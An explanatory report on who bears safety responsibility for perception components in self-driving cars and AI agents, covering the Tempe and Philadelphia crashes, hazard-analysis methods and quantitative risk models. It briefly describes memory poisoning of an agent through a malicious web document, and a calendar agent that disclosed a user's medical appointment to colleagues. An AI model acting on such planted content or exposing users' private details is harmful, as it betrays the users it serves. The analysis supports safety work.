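# Assigning safety responsibility to perception components in agentic AI systems

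## Perception components, acting systems and three kinds of responsibility

Many AI systems that act in the world or in software depend on models that take no actions themselves. A self-driving car brakes and steers based on the output of an object detector. A shopping agent clicks a button because of an image caption, and an office assistant sends a payment because a search model ranked a document first. When such a system does harm, often one model made the mistake and another carried out the harmful action, and different companies may have built the two. Assigning safety responsibility means deciding who has to make each part good enough for its use, whose error caused a given harm, and who bears the cost.

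A crash in Philadelphia has this structure. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free driving mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 at 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered the Ford's last two seconds of data and reported them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The car combines radar and camera signals into one estimate of what is ahead, consisting of a distance, a label (moving or stationary) and a confidence from 0 to 5. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, six consecutive records showed "no vehicle" as the distance to the Elantra fell from roughly 50 to 20 metres. At 0.4 seconds, the estimate changed to a stationary vehicle at 15 metres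 with confidence 0. Emergency braking requires confidence 5, so the car did not command the brakes. The driver, whose job in this mode is to watch the road, did not brake either. NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit and thought she was probably using her phone.

The fused radar and camera estimate comes from a *perception component*, a model that turns sensor data, images or stored documents into information for another model and takes no action itself. The Ford as a whole is an *acting system*, which uses this information to choose and carry out actions. Any part that receives the estimate, such as the braking logic, is a *downstream component*. The *supplier* builds or publishes the perception component, the *integrator* builds it into an acting system, and the *operator* runs the finished system. The same company can be all three.

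"Acting system" is a broader term than "AI agent". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses "agent" only for systems built around a language model that perceive their surroundings, keep a state from turn to turn, plan, and change things through software tools or messages to other agents. A car with no language model is an acting system but not an agent in this sense.

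### Three systems and what passes inside them

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a driving pipeline that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A detector uses laser, radar and camera signals to locate an object and label it vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". A tracker links successive detections to work out the object's heading and speed. The software then assigns most objects a goal based on their label (for a vehicle in a lane, following the lane) and predicts their paths. If a predicted path crosses the car's own, the planner steers or brakes.

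A detector essentially passes a tracker a box with a position and a label. If it passes only the winning label, the output is the same whether the detector scored an object 51 to 49 or 99 to 1 between "vehicle" and "bicycle", even though a tiny change in the input can flip the label in the first case. Uber's software lost further information because path prediction discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, and her label switched repeatedly between vehicle, other and bicycle. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not place her squarely in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, although the pipeline had already received the positions that showed her crossing.

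Some web agents use images to decide where to click. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2024) studies several of them in a test environment with a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. It represents each agent as a graph, with components as nodes and the data passed between them as arrows. In one design, a captioner, which is a model that describes images in words, turns each product photo into text, and a language model reads the text and chooses the next click. The caption carries no confidence score, and the language model misses anything the caption leaves out unless it also receives the photo. The caption also arrives as ordinary text, even though the photo it describes may have been uploaded by a seller with an interest in the outcome. Other web agents replace the captioner with an image encoder, which outputs vectors (long lists of numbers).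 These can preserve much more of the picture than a sentence does, but people cannot read them.

The document agent works from stored text. Suppose a company lets one handle refunds. A retriever converts the customer's request and every passage in the company's files into vectors, ranks the passages by closeness to the request, and passes the top few to a language model, which writes a tool call, such as a command to the payment system. An outdated refund policy can rank above the current one because the ranking measures how close passages are to the request, not how accurate they are. If the retriever passes on ten passages and the right one ranks eleventh, the language model has no indication that it was left out. The model also doesn't receive the passages' scores, dates or authorship unless the integrator sends them. The damage can also come later. Chu describes how a malicious document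 from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and steer an unrelated session weeks later.

### Where the boundary lies

Sometimes another firm supplies the perception component. Velodyne made the laser scanner on Uber's car and the unit that first processed its data. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it took over, so Volvo's perception components gave no protection during automated driving, even if they worked. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

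In other cases the component is a module that the integrator wrote, like Uber's detector. Either way the design is *modular*, which means its parts are separate and exchange outputs that have a defined meaning. An *end-to-end* system is a single network trained to go straight from input to action. Robot models that map camera images and a written instruction to arm movements are end-to-end, and many contain an image encoder that another organisation pretrained on a large collection of pictures. These models still have a supplier and an integrator, but the boundary between their work is inside the network.

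An engineer can check a bounding box against the pedestrian it should surround, but the individual numbers in a vector have no correct values to check against. This makes a *misperception*, an output that differs from the truth about its input, hard to define for an encoder. The nearest equivalent is giving almost the same vector to two scenes that call for different actions. If the integrator keeps training the whole network, the encoder's weights may also change, and the supplier's test results then apply to a model that is no longer in the robot. A modular interface lets engineers measure perception errors, but it loses information when it reduces an uncertain object to a single label, which an end-to-end network does not have to do.

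### Error, failure, hazard and harm

Here, an *error* is a misperception, such as reporting "no vehicle" when an Elantra is in the lane. A *system failure* occurs when the acting system doesn't do what it should, which in this case is brake. A *hazard* is a state that can lead to harm, such as approaching a stopped car at 72 mph, and *harm* is the injury or loss itself.

Each can occur without the next. If the Ford had missed a car parked on the far side of the barrier, the error would have caused no harm. A *hazardous misperception* is therefore a misperception, or a sequence of them, that can lead a particular acting system to cause harm. Whether a misperception is hazardous also depends on the *operating conditions*, which are the places, weather, users, documents and tasks for which the builders intend the system. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford had been travelling at the posted 45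 mph, its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

A system can also fail when its perception is correct. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles even when the sensors detect them. Ford told NTSB that it chose this because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can look like stopped cars, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. At 72 mph, the cruise control would therefore not have slowed the car even with perfect detection, and only emergency braking could have used that detection.

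Ford's reasoning weighs two kinds of error against each other:

| | A stopped car is in the lane | The lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Component reports a car** | True positive | False positive: the car may brake for an overpass |
| **Component reports no car** | False negative: the car may not brake at all | True negative |

*Recall* is the share of real objects that the component finds, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. For a retriever, recall is the share of relevant passages that it returns. Raising the confidence threshold for reporting an object usually reduces false positives and lowers recall.

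Recall depends heavily on what one counts. Between 1.6 seconds before impact and the impact itself, the Ford made nine records, and the Elantra appears in three, a recall of one third. If one counts cars instead of records, recall is 100 percent, because the component eventually reported the car, though at a distance where the report was of no use. The result for the Tempe crash similarly depends on which label the test requires. The sensors detected something 5.6 seconds before impact, which is a success if any detection counts, but a test that requires the software to identify a pedestrian would record a complete miss, because the software never gave Herzberg that label.

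### Three questions about responsibility

People often say that a company "is responsible" for a component without saying in which sense. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate several senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and three of them correspond to practical questions about perception components. (Their fourth, moral responsibility, concerns who deserves blame.)

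Before the system runs, someone must be responsible for showing that the perception component is good enough. This engineering work is often part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Porter and colleagues treat such duties as *role responsibility* and ask that they be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Even the first of these, clarity, is difficult for perception. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. One described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and breaking it down part by part; another thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements at all. Interviewees could often get from the driving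 function to a rough accuracy figure, but found it much harder to say how good the training data and its labels had to be. When a supplier controls the data and an integrator controls the function, this difficulty arises at the boundary between their responsibilities.

Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the Ford had registered the Elantra with full confidence at 1.6 seconds, and braked with the force NTSB assumes in a similar calculation, it would have hit at very roughly 20 to 25 mph. The misperception was therefore plausibly a cause of the deaths, as were the driver's drinking and speed. The test can identify many causes, and investigators still choose which to emphasize. Eight days before Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode had hit a stationary car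 in San Antonio, and NTSB named the Mach-E's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor. In its probable-cause statement for Philadelphia, NTSB cited the driver's impairment, distraction and speed, along with Ford's poor integration of speed control, but not detection, even though the Philadelphia car recorded its misperception in far more detail.

Legal responsibility concerns who must pay or face punishment. For negligence, the most common route in English-speaking countries, a claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that lies within the duty's scope. Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. Causing harm is therefore not enough for liability. It is not always required either. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) points out that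 the law can hold one party responsible for what another did, as it does with employers. A perception component can have a task and can be a cause, but it is not a legal person, so only people or organisations can have legal duties or be held liable.

In the Tempe crash, the three kinds of responsibility fell on different sets of parties. Uber had the engineering duty because it had built the driving system and was testing it on public roads. NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the company had not adequately managed the risk from known limits of its software, including its inability to classify and predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. NTSB attributed the crash itself to more parties. It gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her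 phone, and also cited Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and thin state supervision. Fewer parties faced legal consequences. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family out of court without admitting liability. Newsday (2023) reported that the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Ryan and colleagues' table of the case lists Uber's failings in risk assessment, driver monitoring, automated braking and safety culture as causal contributions, but marks liability for each as "not tested".

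The NTSB's findings could not have filled those entries, because the agency does not assign fault and federal law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent but object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. They use the term "liability sink" for a person in that position, who is the human nearest the accident and the easiest to sue. In the Philadelphia case, too, it was the driver who faced the criminal charge, DUI homicide. Newsday reported in March 2026 that the court had not yet set a trial date.

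## Tracing how a perception error becomes a harmful action

Engineers can trace the path from a misperception to a harm to determine whether one caused the other and who could have stopped it. They first draw the system as a graph, as Wu and colleagues did for web agents, and label each arrow with what passes along it. One arrow has to run from the action back to the sensors, because braking or clicking changes what the system perceives next. Then they list the ways each output can be wrong. A detection can be missing, invented, misplaced, late or overconfident, and a document can be out of date. They follow each error forward, working out how every component responds to that specific input, until the error either changes an action or disappears. Along the way, they mark which components absorb the error and which amplify it.

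Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in a single camera frame. The tracker fills the gap using her last position and speed, so the planner receives almost the same information as before. If the detector misses her for two seconds, the tracker will probably drop her, and the planner will receive data showing an empty road. The same component makes the same kind of error in both cases, but only the longer miss affects braking.

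### Three methods of hazard analysis

Safety engineers have established methods for this search, which differ mainly in where they start. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from a component and works forward. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt it to AI by listing each failure mode with its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. For the retriever in the refund agent, part of such an analysis might look like this:

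| Retriever's error | Effect on the language model | Possible action | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated policy ranks first | Applies a refund window that has since changed | Pays a refund the company does not owe | The passage's date, if the retriever sends it |
| The current policy ranks eleventh and only ten passages go through | Answers from the other ten | Refuses a refund that is due | Nothing in the ten passages |
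| A policy for another country ranks first | Applies the wrong rules | Pays the wrong amount | A mismatch with the customer's address |

FMEA can miss harm that no single component seems to cause. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to an incorrect action even though each component might pass when tested alone.

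A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards. For a test car with a safety driver to hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian must be in the car's path, the automated system must fail to brake in time, any separate emergency brake must fail to engage, and the driver must fail to intervene. An AND gate joins these conditions because the crash requires all of them. The automated system's failure has an OR gate beneath it because any one of several faults is enough to cause it: the detector misses the pedestrian, the path predictor predicts that she will go elsewhere, or the planner withholds braking.

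Engineers who have probabilities for the branches multiply them at an AND gate and, if the events are rare, add them at an OR gate. Multiplying assumes that the branches fail independently, and Pan and colleagues advise against it without evidence of independence. For example, the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, so a safety driver may be least attentive in a car whose automation usually works.

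System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, map the loops of commands and feedback, identify commands that would be unsafe, and then ask what could lead the controller to issue them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses four prompts for each command: a hazard can arise because the command is absent, is present, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong duration.

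One command the shopping web agent can issue is "place the order". The command is unsafe if the photo shows a different product from the one the user wanted, or if the agent issues it before the delivery charge has loaded. The caption is part of the feedback that leads to the command. It may be wrong, or it may be accurate but leave out the word "replica" printed in a corner of the photo. Either way, the analyst reaches the same constraint, that the agent must not buy based on a caption alone. STPA therefore doesn't require the analyst to decide first whether the captioner failed.

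### What absorbs an error and what amplifies it

A tracker absorbs errors by combining many observations, and a cross-check does so by comparing different sources. A tracker that waits for several matching detections before reporting an object removes false alarms, but it also delays reports of real objects. The physics of driving also absorbs some errors. In an example from *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a car at 130 km/h brakes hard for one second because of a false alarm, and a serious collision follows only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

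A cross-check also needs its own evidence. Pan and colleagues point out that a stage which contributes no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had. A second language model that reads the same caption may catch a mistake in reasoning, but it would need the photo to discover what the caption left out.

Absorption works best on errors that come and go at random. If a detector found 90 percent of objects and erred independently in each frame, it would miss the same object ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts. Real misses come in runs, because an unusual shape or a low sun is usually still there in the next frame. When Oboril and colleagues tested a laser-based detector with about 90 percent recall on 25,200 frames, they found three misses, totaling 17 frames, that could have led to severe or fatal injuries. At five frames a second, they lasted more than a second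 on average, which is longer than many trackers keep an object without a new detection.

A downstream component can adjust for an uncertain output only if it receives information about the uncertainty. The caption "a leather bag" reads the same whether the shopping agent's captioner had high or low confidence in it. Adding a confidence score helps only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of outputs scored 0.9 are correct. Pan and colleagues distinguish calibration from a score's ability to separate good outputs from bad ones, and consider both necessary when a threshold determines whether the system acts. The downstream component also needs a safe rule for low confidence. In the Philadelphia crash, the braking logic received the low confidence score, but its rule for that case was not to brake.

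Correct outputs can cause harm when an integrator uses them outside the conditions or purpose for which the supplier built the component. A refund policy for France may be accurate and current, but an agent that applies it to a customer in Canada will get the refund wrong. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The calendar tool had supplied accurate details that were suitable for finding a free hour, so no accuracy test of the tool would have shown that they were unsuitable for the email.

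### Missing and outdated documents

When a detector loses an object, there is often other evidence that the object exists, since the system detected it a moment ago and radar may still register it. When a retriever misses a document, there is usually no such evidence. Pan and colleagues recommend passing on snippets of the source instead of free-form summaries so that critical facts are not lost between agents, but this protects only what the retriever found. To catch a missed document, the integrator needs a separate record of what the retriever should find, such as a register of current policies that the agent must consult before it pays.

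An omission can also make an outdated document more convincing, since nothing nearby contradicts it. Amazon described a case involving an outdated document after several outages on its website and app in early 2026. An AI tool inferred inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki page, and an engineer followed it, which led to a service incident. The engineer was the last downstream component and could have stopped the error by checking the page's date or asking a colleague. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

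How much AI contributed to the wider set of outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document had first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but no longer did by the time of the meeting Amazon prepared it for. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Neither account changes the path from error to harm in the wiki case, where the software could have passed on bad advice even if it worked exactly as its builders intended.

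### Feedback and the Zoox recall

Every action changes what a system perceives next, so an early misperception can produce worse ones. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building, such as "enter the green door leading to the bedroom". An agent that fails to match a landmark to its instructions may store the wrong location in memory, plan a route from there and turn into the wrong room. It then receives accurate images of the wrong room. Chen and colleagues also note that many errors in a single capability do not make the task fail.

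A July 2026 recall may involve the same mechanism in a car. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, recalled its fleet of 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox described the incident behind the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. On June 20, an empty Zoox car came upon smoke that hid an active fire scene where nobody had put out traffic cones. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no other similar incidents.

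The filing lists reduced visibility as a source of crash risk. If the car did not detect the smoke until it was inside, its own movement had worsened the view it needed for its next decision. But Zoox left the form's field for the cause blank, and "detect and respond" covers two different faults. The perception software may have missed the smoke, or it may have detected the smoke but the planner had no suitable response. The remedy doesn't show which fault occurred, because the software update improved both detection and response. Zoox released the update to the whole fleet on July 15, after an interim measure to keep cars away from active fires.

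Emergency scenes were already a known difficulty. A week before the recall became public, the top US auto safety official had urged self-driving companies to quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The record of Uber's 2018 crash is detailed enough to separate the fault in perception from the faults around it. NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road from the car's left:

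| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
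| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong and unstable labels in the middle column are the perception fault. The sensors still kept registering an object, and the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The right-hand column reflects the design of the path predictor, which discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and assumed they were standing still, so it made a definite, false prediction when it lacked information. When the label briefly stayed the same, it predicted that she would travel along the lane. Keeping the earlier positions would have made the label less important, because they formed a path across the road whatever the object was.

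A correct label might have been enough on its own, but this is uncertain because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their speed to predict that they would cross, provided that it continuously detected them and labelled them as pedestrians. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Jaywalking was therefore part of the real operating conditions, even though the design made little allowance for it.

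At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if this would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. The car therefore hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

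The software limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, and that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking about 2.5 seconds before impact. Most of the lost opportunity to slow the car therefore came from the failure to predict Herzberg's path, and much of the rest came from the braking rules.

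Volvo's own emergency brake, which Uber had switched off, was another chance to keep the perception error from causing harm. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

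Uber afterwards changed nearly every step in this sequence. The new software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the one-second delay even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber and Volvo also changed the radar frequencies and set priorities between their braking commands so that Volvo's system could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing and stopped in time. That version improved both the labels and the path prediction, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A simulation that fed the original labels into the new path predictor would help isolate the predictor's effect.

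The NTSB emphasized the surrounding design. It considered classification errors expected in a system under development, and held that their risk depended on the other layers of protection. On that view, Uber's perception component made an ordinary mistake in a system where most of the safeguards that could have kept it from causing harm had been removed.

### From perception errors to collisions per hour

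A single crash can reveal a path without revealing how often errors will take it. Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose a model for the frequency. It rests on the idea that a perception error causes a collision only if it coincides with a situation in which it matters:

λ = (λ₁ × p₁) + (λ₂ × p₂)

Here λ is the number of collisions per hour. λ₁ is the rate of perception errors that overstate the danger, such as reporting a car that is not there, and p₁ is the probability of being in a situation where such an error leads to a collision, for instance with another car close behind. λ₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for errors that understate the danger, such as missing a stopped car. The mean time between failures, the "MTBF" of the title, is 1/λ. The full model calculates λ separately for different road types and speed ranges, then weights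 each result by the share of time the car spends in those conditions. Engineers can also start with a target collision rate for the car and calculate the highest error rate the detector can have.

The model requires a criterion for which errors count. For a car following another, Oboril and colleagues compare the real and perceived distances to the car ahead with the minimum safe distance. An error that understates the danger counts if the perceived distance is above this minimum while the real distance is below it. A ten-metre error in the car's position may therefore be irrelevant at long range but hazardous at short range.

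They applied the model to missed objects on German motorways, using 150 hours of traffic that other researchers had filmed from drones. They treated a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or if a collision was less than five seconds away. Cars spent 23.4 percent of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, where 30.8 percent of situations were dangerous. For 100 to 130 km/h the figures were 64.0 and 17.6 percent, and for 130 to 180 km/h they were 12.6 and 11.5 percent. The overall probability is

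(0.234 × 0.308) + (0.640 × 0.176) + (0.126 × 0.115) ≈ 0.199

so about one severe miss in five would coincide with a dangerous situation. The laser-based detector's 17 missed frames in 1.4 hours amount to 12.1 an hour. Multiplying by 0.199 gives about 2.4 collisions an hour, or one every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways go about 130,000 hours between accidents with severe or fatal injuries. Oboril and colleagues chose an academic detector purely to illustrate the method and expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

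The figure of 25 minutes also depends on treating each missed frame as a new error. Counting each of the three continuous misses as one error instead gives about 2.3 hours between collisions. Neither count properly accounts for how long a miss lasts. As Oboril and colleagues acknowledge, one 500-frame miss and 100 five-frame misses produce the same error rate in their model, although a tracker could compensate for many of the short ones. They planned to add duration to the model later.

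The model also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, which is a more serious weakness. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road is both harder to classify than an ordinary pedestrian and more likely to be in a car's way. When the same circumstances raise both probabilities, multiplying their averages gives too low a collision rate. The model also leaves out planning errors, on the grounds that formal safety rules can control them if perception is correct. The motorway calculation therefore leaves out most of what went wrong in Tempe. The sensors had registered Herzberg, and a count of missed objects would not include the discarded positions, the delayed braking or the disabled Volvo system.

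## Deriving a component's permitted error rate from a system safety target

Oboril and colleagues' model estimates a collision rate from a detector's errors. Engineers who write requirements have to do the reverse. They start with a collision rate that people will accept and derive an error rate that a supplier can test. They can't use "95 percent recall" as that error rate, because it doesn't specify which objects the detector misses or for how long.

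Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind 80 stopped cars in an hour, and its detector has 55 frames in which to find each one, or 4,400 in all. At 95 percent recall, it misses the stopped car in 220 of those frames. If the misses are spread evenly, at two or three per car, the tracker fills the gaps and there is no collision. If they all fall on the same four cars, the detector never detects those cars and the vehicle may hit all four.

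Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a requirement that specifies only recall would accept a monitor that sounds all the time. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested vision-language models as monitors for construction workers at risk of being struck by machines. On ordinary site photographs for one safety rule, one model, Qwen, flagged 93 percent of the real hazards but correctly cleared only 11 percent of the safe scenes, because it labeled almost every worker near a machine as endangered. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an object detector's internal activity for signs of failure. The best version had a false-alarm rate of 0.24 at 50 percent recall, but every version's rate exceeded 0.9 at 99 percent recall.

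Testing only the finished car would avoid the need to set error rates for components, but proving a low enough failure rate that way would take a large fleet and many years. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assured a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They got little help from the industry's standards. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limits of perception and decision-making, suggests breaking an acceptable risk for the vehicle down into performance figures for components, but they find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in cars, assumes that someone has already done it.

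### Splitting the risk budget

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to do it, which they call the Integration Safety Case for Perception, or ISCaP. It begins with an upper limit on the probability that, in any given frame, the car is in a crash that a misperception caused. Engineers treat this limit as a budget and divide it among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it, such as waiting to turn left and failing to detect an oncoming car for a certain number of frames. The patterns must not overlap, so their shares simply add up:

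P(crash) ≤ B₁ + B₂ + … + R

R is the residual, for crashes that fit none of the listed patterns. Each pattern's share is a product of three factors:

B = E × M × K

E is the exposure, the probability that a given frame ends a situation of this kind. M is the probability that the dangerous sequence of misperceptions occurs during the situation. K is the probability of a crash given both the situation and the misperceptions.

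M depends on conditions such as rain, darkness and crowding, which affect what the detector sees without changing how the car has to drive. ISCaP therefore splits M again, weighting the rate in each condition by the share w of situations in which the condition holds:

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + …

The last step is to relate M, which applies to a sequence of frames, to p, the single-frame miss rate measured in testing the detector. This requires an assumption about how misses in successive frames are related.

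Salay and colleagues call the rate p a *risk-aware metric*. Testers measure it only on frames from the relevant situation and condition, and count only the errors that belong to the pattern. If the pattern is hitting a stopped car ahead, testers check only whether the detector found that car. Missing a cyclist on the far pavement lowers ordinary recall but doesn't change this metric, though it may count under another pattern.

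Exposure and crash rate depend on the vehicle and its roads, which the integrator knows. The supplier can measure p, but only after learning from the integrator which frames and errors matter. When the supplier retrains the detector, the patterns stay the same and only the values of p need to be measured again.

The calculation assumes that every other part of the car works as designed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) combined perception failures with failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how to react. The accident risk depended mainly on how often the policy failed after correct and timely detection, because perception failures were rare in the model. Lowering the permitted perception error rate in such a car would reduce accident risk very little.

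### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full. The detector, PointPillars, finds objects in laser scans at 10 frames a second. The car operates in the conditions of the KITTI dataset, which are clear summer days in a small German city, and drives at up to 40 km/h (11.11 metres a second). Braking comfortably from that speed takes about 5.5 seconds, so the approach to a stopped car lasts at most 55 frames.

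Physics and simulation give the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash. If the car loses sight of the obstacle 19.65 metres away and accelerates for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even its hardest braking can no longer prevent a collision. The tracker holds on to an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector must miss the obstacle at least 14 times to cause a crash. To be cautious, any 14 misses in the 55 frames, consecutive or not, are assumed to end in a crash (K = 1), although two separate runs of nine misses would do no harm.

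They then tested the detector on frames with a car ahead, separating out crowded scenes, meaning those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. To allow for sampling error they added a margin to the measured miss rate m, using the number of frames N and a 99 percent confidence level:

p = m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of at least 14 in 55 frames is

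M = Σ (55 choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 14 to 55.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate, m | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Per-frame bound, p | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes, w | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

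The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so E = 1.11 / 500 ≈ 0.0022. The result is

B = 0.0022 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × 1 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

Each frame lasts a tenth of a second, so over the 36,000 frames in an hour this comes to about 0.008 crashes, or one every 125 hours. That is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the example covers only one pattern and leaves R open. Still, the bound is too high to justify putting a car on the road.

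### Three misses in 67 frames

Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of M, although they are rare and the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the detector was tested on only 67 crowded frames. It missed three, a rate of 0.045, and with so little data the margin raises p to 0.110. Under the binomial formula, that increase makes 14 misses about 20,000 times as likely. Without the margins, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1 percent of M.

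If the test had included 1,479 crowded frames with the same miss rate, the final bound would have been about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a ninth of the published figure, with no change to the detector. An integrator who needs a lower bound should therefore collect more frames of crowded scenes before asking the supplier for a better model. The same applies to any other condition or group of people with few test frames.

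The margin for crowded scenes is too small because the formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly with only three misses. An exact binomial limit at the same confidence is about 0.154 instead of 0.110, which would raise the final bound about sixteenfold.

### What the independence assumption hides

The example can also be worked backwards from the limit of one collision in a billion hours in Habibullah and colleagues' interviews. With 80 stopped cars an hour and independent misses, the detector could meet that limit while missing the car ahead in 2.2 percent of frames. A requirement this easy to meet is a reason to doubt the formula, which depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent.

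Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate to treat a detector's misses as independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it every time. They also treat errors caused by rain as independent, since rain disturbs each scan differently. They propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars as future work.

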